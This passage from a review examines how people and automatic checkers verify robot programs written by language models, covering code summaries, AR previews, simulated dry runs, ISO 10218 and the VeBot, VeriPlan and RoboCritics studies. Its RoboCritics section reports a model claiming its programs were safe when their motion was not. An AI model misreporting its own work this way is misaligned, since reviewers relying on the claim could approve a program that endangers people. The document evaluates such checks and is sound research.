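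Liu and colleagues compared this system with one that gave general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into steps. Twelve people used each version. All 24 completed all three tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in time taken, number of requests or usability ratings. In the third task, people with the grounded descriptions averaged 4.5 requests and the other group averaged 2.4.

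The interviews and recordings were more favourable to the grounded descriptions. People who had them were better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it. One task was to count how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. A participant saw from the description that the program was using the "Host City" column, which lists where the games took place, and redirected it to the column of winners. An end user would need to catch the same kind of misunderstanding in a robot program.

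Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many faults participants found. Also, 14 of the 24 participants were moderately or highly experienced programmers, and only three had little or no programming experience.

Another problem is that someone checking a robot program before its first run has no result to make them suspicious. The spreadsheet program has already run when the user reads the description, and the journalist in the example looks at the steps only because she has noticed the empty cells.

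### Can a correct description hide a fault?

*ColDeco* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that a description can confirm that the program matches the user's request without helping the user find errors. One example is a program that creates people's initials. According to its description, the program joins the first characters of the first, middle and last names. This is correct and sounds sensible, but the program returns nothing for the two people in the table without a middle name.

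ColDeco, an inspection tool for Excel, therefore combines template-based descriptions with two other aids. Helper columns show the intermediate results of a calculation. Summary rows group the rows that the program treats the same way and show one example from each group. In the initials program, the groups are the nine people with a middle name and the two without.

A plain-language summary of a robot program can be accurate and still leave out some cases. For example, "Move the red block five centimetres at a time until it is no longer left of the bowl" accurately describes a program from *Code as Policies*, but a user can't learn from it what happens if the gripper keeps missing the block.

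Ferdowsi and colleagues tested ColDeco with 24 spreadsheet users, 18 of them at least moderately experienced programmers. Participants had up to seven minutes to decide whether a program's output matched the task. Each person judged two correct programs and two with a bug that affected only a few rows. They had the helper columns for half of the tasks.

Participants judged the sound programs correctly in 43 of 48 cases, so there were at most five false alarms. They judged the faulty programs correctly in only 20 of 48 cases, were wrong in 12, and ran out of time in 16. The faulty programs were also more complex, so the bugs may not explain the whole difference.

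On one of the faulty programs, 7 of 12 people gave the right answer without the helper columns and 2 of 12 with them. Ferdowsi and colleagues did not find a statistically significant difference in performance, and they suspect that users had to expand the columns too many times to reach the error. They still tentatively conclude that ColDeco helps people judge generated code, assuming that people would do better without the time limit. This assumption is plausible, but the study doesn't show that it is true.

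Participants rated the descriptions 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average. However, everyone had them for every task, so it is unknown whether people would have found fewer bugs without them.

### When the summary states the intention

A language model that describes its own code has usually also seen the user's request, so it may describe what the user wanted instead of what the code does. The names and comments in the code can mislead it in the same way.

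Vemprala and colleagues published a clear example of an explanation that contradicts its program, without commenting on the error. ChatGPT wrote a program for a robot that catches a basketball. The program sets the robot's speed to 0.5 times its distance from the ball, so the robot travels at a speed of 2 when the ball is 4 units away and at 0.5 when it is 1 unit away. ChatGPT's explanation correctly describes the speed as proportional to the distance, but concludes that "the robot will move faster as it gets closer to the ball". The preceding sentence of the explanation describes the velocity as constant. A reader who relied on this explanation would expect the robot to speed up as it nears the ball, when it actually slows down.

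Models also add details. ChatGPT introduced the omelette program as code for making an omelette "for an elderly person", although neither the request nor the code mentions one. This detail is harmless, but a model could also describe a step that the code lacks, such as turning off the stove.

Cocobo's explanations and flowcharts carry the same risk, which the critics in *RoboCritics* avoid by examining the recorded motion.

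### How can a developer test a summary?

One way to test a summary is to give it back to the model as a request and compare the new program with the original. Liu and colleagues did this with 126 spreadsheet problems based on questions from an online forum and 191 requests from their participants. They compared the programs' outputs rather than their code because Codex sometimes added harmless lines, such as a command to print the table. In both sets, the two programs produced the same output about 85 percent of the time.

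A failed test doesn't show whether the description left something out or the model interpreted it differently. A description can also pass while giving the user no information about the code. Codex ran with a setting that keeps its answers as consistent as possible, so the user's original request would usually produce the same program again. The description "Make an omelette" could therefore pass even if the program left the stove on.

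For a robot, the comparison should also cover the path and speed in a simulator, not just where the objects end up.

Deriving the text from the program's structure is safer. Liu and colleagues use conventional software, rather than a language model, to write their descriptions. The software first translates the Python code into a simpler list of operations, then assigns a phrase to each one. This is harder than replacing words, because the same square brackets can select a column in one place and the first letter of a word in another. The software handled only part of the spreadsheet library and failed to produce a description for 13 of the 159 requests in the group that used it.

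Many robot libraries are small enough for engineers to write a phrase for every function. The omelette library has four functions. Such phrases could also reveal library faults. In the drone program, the summary could say "Take the drone's direction in degrees and calculate its cosine as if it were in radians". An end user might not understand this, but a programmer who had missed the error in the code would be much more likely to notice it in the summary.

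This method depends on the engineers describing each function correctly, since a wrong phrase would appear in every summary that used it. Functions the model writes itself have no ready-made phrase, so the software would have to break them into library calls. The software also can't summarise code that doesn't exist yet, such as the code that `parse_obj` requests from a model during the run.

Ye and Yin (2026) tested a similar idea in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, using rules for automated systems such as vehicles and robots. A language model turns a requirement into a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measurements may change over time. The system then translates the formula back into ordinary language, taking the limits and times from the formula without guessing what the user meant.

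In one example, the user wants a blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The system answers that the blind will be closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user can see the mistake without knowing the notation. After a correction, the model replaces the symbol for "at some point" with the one for "throughout".

On 500 requirements, these back-translations agreed with expert judgements in 99.5 percent of cases. This kind of feedback raised strong models' share of correct formulas from about 89 percent to between 98.0 and 99.2 percent. Most of the gain disappeared when the model was told only to try again, so the content of the feedback mattered. But Ye and Yin warn that a formula may be wrong even if the user accepts it.

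These figures probably won't fully apply to robot programs, because the meaning of a call such as `use_item("stove")` depends on code that isn't in the program, whereas every symbol in a formula has a fixed meaning.

### Is a faithful text enough?

An earlier experiment with the same notation had a much less encouraging result. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 cases, participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game. The rules appeared as formulas, decision trees or English text with each condition on its own line.

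Participants chose the right answer out of three 45 percent of the time on average. They did not do significantly better with the English text than with the formulas or the trees. They also tended to approve the rules. They were usually right when the rules were sound, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a losing plan. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

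The two experiments probably had different results because they gave readers different tasks. In Ye and Yin's system, the user compares a sentence with what they want, and can easily see that "at some point" doesn't mean "throughout". In the capture-the-flag experiment, even when the rules were in English, participants had to work out what the rules would lead to, including whether a robot could obey all of them and still run into an opponent.

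Checking a robot program requires both recognising wrong steps and keeping track of how the steps change the robot's surroundings. In a step summary of a program for making an omelette, an end user can easily see that the robot fetches eggs when they wanted pancakes. To notice that the stove stays on, they have to keep track of its state until the program ends.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted faults in robot programs and measured how many of them people find by reading a summary. Claims that people can read and check such programs are easier to find. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026), for example, describes its generated scripts as transparent and human-readable, so that users can inspect and refine them. Siu and colleagues had already looked for evidence for similar claims about formal rules. They found 25 relevant papers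 from 2012 to 2022, and in none of them was anyone other than the authors asked to interpret the rules.

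## What do simulated runs and augmented-reality previews show that code does not?

Someone who reads a program, or an accurate summary of it, still has to work out what the robot will do. A dry run shows them part of this by executing the program in simulation, where they can watch a virtual arm move through a virtual workspace. An augmented-reality preview draws the planned motion over the real workspace, using a headset, tablet or projector. Both can reveal scene faults, but a dry run covers only one scene and shows only what the simulator models.

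### From program to preview

A preview needs a model of the scene, a program to run in it, a planned motion and a way to display the result. *Enabling Waypoint Generation for Collaborative Robots using LLMs and Mixed Reality* (Fang, Zieliński and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with all four. The user wears a HoloLens 2, a Microsoft headset that adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the room, and asks the robot to move things between two stools.

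1. Scene model: The researchers scan the room and load the scan into Unity, a game engine, together with a model of the robot arm. They name the objects and set by hand the boundaries that the software uses to detect collisions. A sphere around the robot marks roughly how far it can reach.
2. Program: The language model receives the request and a summary of the scene. It writes code that produces a series of waypoints, the points through which the end of the arm should pass.
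3. Motion planning: Software calculates the joint angles that bring the arm to each waypoint and a path from one to the next. The result is a trajectory, which gives the position of every joint over time.
4. Display: The headset shows the waypoints as red spheres in the room. Once the user approves them, the system sends them to the robot.

The user's approval in this example covers the spheres but not the trajectory, because the manufacturer's control box plans the real robot's path between the waypoints. The elbow of the arm could therefore swing through a space that looked empty in the preview. The planner in Unity also ignores singularities, which are arm positions where a small movement of the hand can require a very fast movement of a joint.

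The scene model can also be wrong. Fang and colleagues assume that objects stay where they are, and they align the virtual scene with the real one by hand. If somebody moves a stool after the scan, the software plans around its old position. A user with a headset might notice this because they can see the real stool next to the spheres, but someone viewing only the virtual scene on a monitor would have no reason to suspect an error. The researchers did not test the system with users.

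### Which faults can a viewer see?

What a viewer can see depends on the simulator and the display:

| Fault | What a dry run can show | When the fault stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Target out of reach | The arm stops short, or the simulator reports an error | The virtual robot stands in a different place from the real one |
| Collision | The arm hits an object or passes through it | The object is missing from the scene model |
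| Unexpected path | The arm swings through a place where someone stands | The preview shows only waypoints |
| Excessive speed | The arm moves visibly too fast | The preview is a still picture, or the playback doesn't run in real time |
| Dangerous branch | The robot carries out the dangerous action | The simulated scene never triggers the branch |
| Excessive force | The object slips, bends or breaks | The simulator doesn't model contact forces |
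| Stove left on | The stove is still hot at the end | The simulator doesn't model the stove's state |

In the omelette program, a dry run could show that the robot pours the eggs onto the shelf where the pan used to be. But if the simulator models shapes and positions without heat, the kitchen will look safe when the program ends after the robot touches a stove knob. A reader of the step-by-step summary would at least see that using the stove is the robot's last action.

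A dry run is better than the code for checking where the arm goes, but inspectors still need to read the code because it is often better for checking what the program leaves undone.

### Programs that failed only in RobotStudio

The August 2026 study that connected a language model to ABB's RobotStudio gives examples of faults that text checks missed. In one task, a robot with a suction cup had to move boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The program released each box with the end of the tool 140 mm above the bottom of the box. That was 40 mm above the top of an orange box, which was 100 mm tall, but 60 mm below the top of a green box, which was 200 mm tall. Because the release point was inside the green box, the suction cup failed to let go.

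*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* describes a program whose code was well formed and whose targets were all within the arm's reach, but in simulation the box stayed stuck to the suction cup after the program switched off the suction. The software detected the fault by checking whether the box still moved with the tool and whether it had stayed near its intended place on the pallet. The corrected program raised the release point by another 100 mm. Someone watching the simulation could probably have seen the fault too, but the study did not test human viewers.

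The simulation revealed this fault only because the virtual box had the right height. If an engineer had changed the real boxes without updating the simulator, the dry run would have succeeded.

Another pair of tasks was to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. The program for the orange boxes worked on the first attempt. The green boxes went onto a different pallet, and the first two attempts failed because the arm could not reach some targets. The third attempt placed six boxes correctly before the controller reported that a wrist joint was out of range. The program had been returning the arm to a stored home position with that joint turned to about 112 degrees. In the final version, the arm first moves to a position with the joint near zero, and the controller then takes a safer path back to the home position.

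Someone who watched only the first box or two of this third attempt would have had no reason to reject it. A preview that shows one cycle of a repetitive task can miss faults that build up over several cycles.

The simulated runs still required experts. People built the virtual workstation, including its tools and signals, and selected the manuals and example programs that the model used. They also started each task, decided when to run a corrected program, and confirmed the final results. The evidence comes from a few tasks in one simulated workstation, so it shows that simulation can reveal such faults but not how many it would catch in general. The researchers did not validate the connection to a safety controller, the separate computer that monitors a robot cell for dangerous conditions.

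### How well do people spot a collision in a preview?

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, measured whether people can recognise a dangerous motion before it happens. They asked 32 novices to judge whether each of 14 arm movements by a Baxter robot would hit any of the blocks covering a table.

Every participant used three methods. With a HoloLens, they saw the arm's future positions as blue shapes over the real table, which they could walk around. On a monitor, they saw the same shapes in a virtual scene, which they could rotate with a mouse and keyboard. With the third method, they had no preview. They watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

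| What participants used | Correct judgements | Mean time per movement |
|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 12.0 seconds |
| Monitor | 66% | 19.4 seconds |
| No preview, stop button | 60% | Not comparable |

Someone who guessed would be right about half the time. The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, but the difference between the monitor and no preview could be due to chance. The result was similar for a measure that corrects for people who call too many movements dangerous. (The abstract says that the headset reduced the time by 62 percent. The reported averages give a reduction of 38 percent, and 62 percent is how much longer people took with the monitor.)

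Even with the headset, participants misjudged almost one movement in four. Rosen and colleagues report only combined scores, so it is unclear how many of these errors were missed collisions rather than false alarms.

The comparison also has some weaknesses. Everyone started without a preview, so practice may have improved their later scores. The monitor showed the blocks as a cloud of points from a depth camera, while people wearing the headset saw the real blocks, so part of the headset's advantage may come from a clearer view of the obstacles. A clearer view would still be useful, because the viewer can check the planned motion against the real table even if the scene model is wrong.

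The movements in this experiment did not come from a language model, though that probably matters little for judging a collision. The participants also knew exactly what to look for, while someone checking a generated program has to consider speed, missing steps and misunderstood requests as well. The 2017 headset had a small field of view and drew virtual objects in front of real ones that should have hidden them, so newer headsets may do better. No later experiment seems to have repeated the comparison for generated programs.

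The ratings are another reason not to measure usability in place of detection. Participants rated the stop button the most usable, slightly but not significantly above the headset, although their judgements were least accurate with the stop button. With the monitor, they felt less able to predict collisions than with no preview, but they scored better.

### Does a headset help people repair or write a program?

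Two newer experiments involve headsets and robot arms, but neither measured whether people notice faults. In *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, Kumar, Simangunsong and colleagues (2025) told participants what had gone wrong. A robot elsewhere in the laboratory had scattered six cubes around its workstation. Participants had to find the cubes with the robot's camera, pick each one up, look at the sticker on its underside, and put it in the right bin.

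The 21 participants wore the same headset for all three versions of the task, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a headset and a desktop computer. In mixed reality, they saw a virtual robot on the real table. In virtual reality, the table was virtual too. In the third version, they saw only the video from two cameras. The 20 people included in the analysis took an average of 3 minutes 57 seconds in mixed reality, 4 minutes 15 seconds in virtual reality and 4 minutes 16 seconds with the cameras.

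So a virtual copy of the workspace didn't save time by itself. Kumar and colleagues think the real table helped people orient themselves, and one participant said virtual reality was disorienting without a physical reference point. The same may be true of previews of generated programs. Some participants finished while cubes were still lying around, which is closer to a failure of inspection than slowness is. The researchers used the number of leftover cubes to adjust the times but did not compare how often people left cubes behind with each interface.

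In *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality*, Leins, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied people who wrote a robot program themselves. They randomly assigned 71 participants to two groups. One group learned to program a robot arm with the manufacturer's control tablet and a PDF manual. The other used a headset that had equivalent controls and also showed the robot's coordinate axes, the direction each joint would turn, and the programmed waypoints with lines between them.

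The headset made no significant difference to usability or reported mental effort. Average usability scores were 82.6 with the headset and 79.3 without it. The headset group finished the roughly 25-minute task about three and a half minutes sooner on average. Participants could change their program until it ran correctly, and the researchers did not record whether participants noticed each error in the preview or only after the robot had moved.

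The headset may have helped people who find it hard to picture objects in three dimensions, a benefit that would not be visible in the average. All participants took a mental rotation test, scored from 0 to 20. In the conventional group, each extra point on the test was associated with a usability score about 1.5 points higher. In the headset group, the increase was about 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Leins and colleagues suggest that the headset made up for weaker spatial ability, which is plausible because people wearing it didn't have to imagine where an axis points. But the study was too small to test whether this relationship differed between the groups, and a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

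(Leins, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Instruction*, report practically the same averages for 36 users of the same headset application. They are probably the same people, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

A preview can also make people feel safer. In *ARviz* (2021), a headset showed people a mobile robot through a wall, with an arrow marking its direction of travel. They rated the risk of a collision at 2.3 on average, compared with 4.1 without the headset. People who feel safe may pay less attention to the robot, which is dangerous if a faulty program or an outdated scene model makes the arrow wrong.

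### How many dry runs are enough?

A dry run shows only the branches that the program takes in one scene. If a program is dangerous in 5 percent of scenes, such as those where the gripper drops a cup, a single dry run in a randomly chosen scene has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem. The chance that ten independent runs all miss it is about 60 percent (0.95 to the tenth power).

The user needs 59 runs to have at least a 95 percent chance of seeing the dangerous branch at least once. The chance of missing it in all n runs is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 percent or less when n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58.4.

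| Share of scenes with the dangerous branch | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A program that fails in 18 percent of scenes has about a 5 percent chance of passing 15 in a row, so it is not surprising that most of the remaining failures in *MARGIN* came from programs that had passed all 15 of their practice scenes.

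These numbers hold only if the viewer recognises the danger every time it appears. A viewer who notices it three times out of four needs 79 runs instead of 59, which would take about 40 minutes at half a minute per run. An end user is unlikely to spend that long checking a request to put away a cup.

The runs must also be independent, and the simulated scenes must resemble the real ones. Running the same scene ten times in a simulator that always gives the same result counts as one test. If the simulated gripper never drops anything, even a thousand runs won't trigger the branch that handles a dropped object.

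Choosing scenes deliberately is much quicker than waiting for a rare one to occur. Anyone who can read the apple loop knows to try it once with an apple and once without, and the run without an apple would reveal the endless loop. A system could also list a program's conditions and offer a simulated run for each outcome, so that users wouldn't have to find the conditions in the code. Simulating every combination becomes difficult for longer programs, because ten independent yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways.

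Running every branch doesn't guarantee that a fault will appear, either. The drone program uses the wrong angle unit every time it calculates a step, but zero degrees and zero radians are the same angle. If the simulated drone starts facing zero degrees, with the goal straight ahead and nothing in the way, it flies correctly. The user would need to turn the drone or move the goal to see the error, but has no reason to do so unless they already suspect the angle.

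### The first run on the real robot

In industry, a slow run on the real robot usually follows the simulation. A technician selects a manual mode and watches the arm run the program at reduced speed. They typically hold an enabling device, a switch they must keep pressed for the robot to move.

The international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has rules for this mode. The standard covers an automatic mode, a manual mode at reduced speed and a manual mode at high speed, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. The mode selector should be lockable, for example with a key. Technicians also call the reduced-speed mode T1 or teach mode, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. IBF Solutions lists the reduced-speed limit as 250 mm per second in a table of safety functions from the second part of the standard.

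At that speed, the arm travels 25 cm during a person's one-second reaction time, compared with a metre at one metre per second, plus its stopping distance in either case. The limit is also a safety function with its own reliability requirement, so it shouldn't depend on the speed that the generated program requests.

The slow run uses the real objects, the real gripper and the real position of the robot, so it can reveal faults caused by errors in the scene model, such as a missing shelf that nobody had scanned. But the speed limit hides excessive speeds in the program. A movement that would spill a cup at full speed may look gentle at 250 mm per second. The slow run also covers only one scene, and repeating it 59 times would take much longer than in a simulator.

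The second part of the standard's 2025 edition shifts the emphasis from the robot system to the robot application, which includes the workpieces and the task program (ISO, 2025). According to its introduction, the risk depends partly on programs. According to the first part, only an application, not a robot by itself, can be validated for work alongside people (ISO, 2025). A new program changes the application, so an earlier validation of the robot's workstation doesn't automatically cover whatever a language model writes afterwards.

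The chapter on verification and validation in the standard's second part has headings on guards, protective devices, the settings of safety functions and the limits for contact with the human body. None is specifically about whether a task program's logic is correct. The chapter focuses on making sure that the workstation protects people, which would also limit the harm from a bad program that nobody had noticed.

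Most of these protections are missing in a home kitchen. The ISO 10218 series applies to industrial workplaces where the public has restricted or no access and the people working with the robot are adults. A person who asks a household robot for an omelette has no fence around the stove and probably isn't holding an enabling switch.

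## Can automatic checkers take over part of the inspection?

Few people would watch 59 simulated runs of a program that puts away a cup, but an automatic checker can measure every moment of all of them. It finds only faults that someone has described in advance and that appear in its input. Some checkers read the program text, some read a formal model of the plan, and others read the execution trace, which is a run's time-stamped record of joint angles, positions and distances.

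### A stricter language for the program text

The text filter in *Code as Policies* looks for a few forbidden Python expressions. A text checker can do much more if the language model writes in a small language made for the robot. Two projects from Sun Yat-sen University take this approach. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025) uses a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, to reject faulty programs before they reach the robot. The model receives the error messages and corrects its program until it passes.

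Nie and colleagues presented their system, VeBot, at DATE 2026, a conference on electronic design and testing. Most lines in VeBot's language are single robot actions, such as `goto 1, 4, 90;`, which sends the robot to a point and turns it to face a given direction. The compiler checks the program in three steps:

1. It splits the text into words, numbers and symbols. `x = 123.23.45;` fails because a number can't have two decimal points.
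2. It checks how these pieces fit together. `goto 1, 4;` fails because the direction is missing.
3. It checks rules about meaning. `goto` fails if no earlier line has started the mapping software, and `grasp` fails if it receives coordinates instead of an object.

The third step catches some library faults that a human reader would have to look up, but it can't catch a value that is legal but wrong. For example, the command `turnleft` takes an angle in degrees. If the task calls for a quarter turn and the model writes 1.57, the same angle in radians, the robot turns by less than two degrees. None of the published rules would reject this program, because 1.57 is also a legal number of degrees.

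### Checking the route while the robot drives

VeBot also compares each instruction with the robot's map, because checking the text alone cannot reveal that someone has moved a sofa into the robot's way. `forward 3` requires three metres of free space, `grasp "cup"` requires a cup within the arm's reach, and `goto` requires a point that the robot can get to.

The map is often incomplete at the start, so VeBot checks the program in segments. In one example, the robot has to fetch a remote control from a table at a point it hasn't mapped yet. The checker can't determine whether the robot can get there, so it sends the robot to the nearest reachable place on the known map. The robot's sensors fill in more of the map, and the checker continues from there. It also pauses at a condition such as `if "remote" in item`, because the result depends on what the camera will detect. Later it finds that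 the robot can't reach the last destination in the program, and the language model has to rewrite that part.

By then, the robot has driven off to look for the remote control. Anyone who had read and approved the whole program at the start would have approved a line that later changed. VeBot makes the robot less likely to hit something, but it doesn't produce a finished, verified program that someone could inspect before the run.

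On 35 simulated household tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88 percent of the time with each of five language models, while the other methods stayed below 60 percent. Nie and colleagues also ran 15 tasks on a real robot. These are the results for the models with the lowest and highest success rates:

| Method | Qwen-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| *Code as Policies*, no further checks | 20% | 40% |
| The same, with Python's error messages sent back to the model | 33% | 47% |
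| ProgPrompt, where the model also writes its own checks | 33% | 53% |
| VeBot | 80% | 93% |

The difference is large, even though 93 percent of 15 tasks is only 14 tasks. However, a task counted as a success if the program ran without code errors or failures such as collisions. Some of the simulated tasks were vague requests such as "I am thirsty", and by this definition a robot that fetched an empty bottle in response would have succeeded.

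The comparison also doesn't show how much the checks contributed. VeBot's model wrote in a simpler language than Python, which the others used, and Nie and colleagues didn't test that language without the checks. They also didn't study whether a human reviewer would have found the same errors.

### Who writes the rules for a plan?

A model checker goes through every state that a plan can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule about what may happen and when. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, in which G means "always", F means "at some point" and U means "until". A useful rule for the omelette program would be `G (stoveOn → F stoveOff)`, which means that whenever the stove is on, it must go off at some point. The program would break this rule because it ends with the stove on. But the checker can detect this only if someone has specified that `use_item("stove")`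 turns the stove on.

Most end users can't write such a formula. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people set the rules in ordinary language. The system plans everyday activities and doesn't write robot code, but a robot's user would face the same choices. In one example, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives, P2, P3 and P4, to another room, one at a time. P3 must not be left alone with either of the others. The model checker rejects a plan in which the counsellor takes P2 first, because that leaves P3 alone with P4.

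VeriPlan uses GPT-4 to extract the rules from the user's request and translate them into temporal logic. It then translates them back into ordinary language, and the user ticks the ones that are correct. The user also sets a slider for how strictly the system should enforce each rule. A model checker reports any broken rules to the user and to GPT-4, which has three attempts to produce a valid plan before the user needs to adjust something.

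A sentence can be correct even when the formula paired with it is wrong. One template in the paper pairs "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" with `G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty`. Even on a generous reading, this formula only requires a dinner party at some point from 6:00PM Wednesday onwards, so a plan with the party on Friday would pass. Ye and Yin's system takes the times in its back-translation directly from the formula. In VeriPlan, a language model writes the back-translation, so the model might restore the intended time and hide the mistake.

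### What does 70 percent strict mean?

If a plan breaks a rule whose slider the user has set below full strictness, VeriPlan still accepts the plan and notifies the user. VeriPlan also checks only a sample of the rules, and less strict rules are less likely to be in the sample. A plan could therefore break a rule without the user being notified.

Four of the 12 people who tested VeriPlan said they didn't know what the percentages on its strictness sliders did. One participant, as a kind of negotiation, set the slider to 70 percent for a rule in the hospital's safety protocol that nobody may walk through the hospital without an escort. Six people used the sliders to steer the model, aiming to raise the strictness of rules it kept breaking and lower it for rules it already followed. That may lead to a better plan, but it also makes the checker less likely to detect when the next plan breaks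 a rule that earlier plans followed.

A slider makes sense for a preference, such as having meetings in the morning. A rule that keeps a robot arm away from people shouldn't have a slider, or at least not one that an end user can move.

Participants rated the quality of the full system's output significantly higher than that of a version without any checking features. Lee and colleagues did not plant faulty plans or mistranslated rules, so the ratings don't show how many such errors participants would have caught. There is some evidence that people notice bad rules, though. When the researchers removed the rule-review step, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their request and they couldn't correct it.

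### A valid formula can still describe the wrong task

A model checker's guarantee holds only if the rules and the model of the plan are right. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers test programs for robots and other machines, describes a test called Planetarium in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Planning software could solve 94.4 percent of the translations, but only 24.8 percent described the right task. Newer models probably do better, but a plan is still no use if it solves a different problem from the one the user had.

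Rules can also be incomplete. Li and colleagues mention a benchmark for the computers that control factory equipment, where the obvious safety rule for a valve would have passed sabotaged programs that never finish. Similarly, the apple loop could move the robot through empty space forever and still pass a rule such as "the robot never hits anything". A second rule would have to require the program to end.

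Asking people to approve the rules doesn't solve this problem by itself. In the capture-the-flag experiment, Siu and colleagues found that people who knew formal methods scored only somewhat higher than those who didn't. The researchers suggest asking people to choose the valid set of rules from several, or showing example runs next to the rules.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a method that begins with such example runs. The user labels each run as acceptable or not, and the software discards every formula that conflicts with the label. Where possible, the user also answers questions in ordinary language. The paper's example is a service robot that delivers objects, with a simulated user who knows the right behaviour. A real user may mislabel some runs, and each wrong label could cause the software to discard the correct formula.

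### The five critics in *RoboCritics*

Some dangers appear only when the robot moves. Li and colleagues describe a test in which neural networks controlled robots in simulated kitchens. The robots broke at least one safety rule in 38 to 56 percent of the runs in which they completed the task.

*RoboCritics* checks the motion itself. GPT-4o writes a program for a UR3e, a small industrial arm, and software calculates the movement. The resulting trace records the angle of every joint, the position of every link (the rigid parts between the joints), the distances between links, and the time. Users choose which of five critics to run on it:

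| Critic | What it measures | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space usage | The volume the arm moves through | More than half the permitted workspace | The arm leaves the workspace |
| Collision | The distance between the gripper and each object | Too close | They overlap |
| Joint speed | How fast a point on each link moves | Above the recommended speed | Above the robot's maximum |
| Gripper pose | Whether the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, like a spear | High risk score | Very high risk score |
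| Pinch points | The gap between two parts of the arm | Narrow enough to be a concern | Narrow enough to trap a hand |

The joint-speed critic divides the distance a point travels by the time it takes. Suppose a point on the forearm is at (0.40, 0.10, 0.30), in metres, and 40 milliseconds later it is at (0.43, 0.14, 0.30). It has moved 3 cm along one axis and 4 cm along another:

distance = √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 m

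speed = 0.05 m / 0.04 s = 1.25 m/s

The critic would issue a warning, because the recommended limit in the paper's example warning is 1 m/s. If a revised program takes 60 milliseconds for the same movement, the speed falls to 0.83 m/s and the warning disappears. The critic repeats this calculation for every link at every time step, and a single value above the limit triggers a warning. Someone watching the simulation could easily miss a peak that lasts 40 milliseconds.

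Despite its name, this critic measures how fast the robot's links move through space, not how fast a joint turns. If the wrist rotates at 180 degrees per second, a point 5 cm from its axis moves at only 0.16 m/s, well below the limit. The end of a 40 cm stick in the gripper could be moving at 1.26 m/s at the same moment, but the trace records only the robot's links.

The collision critic has a similar gap. It checks objects only against the gripper, so it would not detect the arm's elbow hitting a shelf. It also covers only the objects in a fixed scene description that the researchers wrote beforehand. If a person isn't in that description, the arm can pass through the place where they are standing without triggering a warning.

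A trace, like a single dry run, covers only one scene. Li and colleagues describe another checker, RoboEval, which runs each program from several starting situations and checks every trace against temporal rules.

### Why not put the rules in the prompt?

A simpler approach is to tell the language model the rules and ask it to check its own program. *RoboCritics* compared this with using the critics on three tasks: recycling, sorting apples and preparing breakfast. In one version, the prompt contained the critics' rules and an instruction to revise any program that might break them. In the other, the critics examined the motion after each attempt and sent the model their findings. Each version had up to five attempts but stopped early if the model declared the program complete and made no more changes.

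The critics also scored the final programs. Each gave two points for no problem, one for a warning and none for an error, so the highest score was ten.

| Task | Rules in the prompt | External critics |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 |
| Average score | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.3 | 5 |

With the rules in its prompt, the model often described its program as safe when the motion wasn't. In one case, the program called `reduce_speed(25)`, which the model described as a step "to enhance safety", but the program still didn't produce safe motion. A reader who found that line might well have been reassured, since the program text doesn't show how fast the arm moves after the reduction.

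This is good evidence that a model's claim to have followed a rule can't replace a measurement. The evidence that external critics lead to better programs is weaker, because there were only three tasks and the scores were equal on one. The external version also had more than twice as many attempts. It could use them because the critics kept finding problems, but part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts alone.

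An average of 7.7 also doesn't mean the programs were safe, because a program whose only problem is a collision scores eight, the same as one with two mild warnings.

### What happened when 18 people used the critics?

The researchers then gave the same three tasks to 18 people aged 19 to 68, with ten minutes for each task. Nine participants had the critics and buttons that asked the language model to fix the problems they found. The other nine had the same system without them. The critics again provided the scores:

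| Task | With critics | Without critics | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 1.22 (0.17 to 2.28) |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 1.23 (0.16 to 2.29) |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 1.67 (−1.10 to 4.44) |

The first two differences were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.027. The third was not, because the scores for breakfast varied so much. But a standard correction for testing three tasks would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and neither of the first two differences would meet it.

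Both groups could read the program in the chat and replay the simulation, so the scores of the group without critics show which problems participants left uncorrected when they had only these two views. On average, their programs lost between 4.4 and 6.1 of the ten points. Participants may have noticed some of these problems without correcting them. For example, they may have seen a fast movement and not minded it, or noticed a narrow gap and not known how to ask for a fix. The researchers didn't record which problems people noticed, so the study doesn't provide a detection rate.

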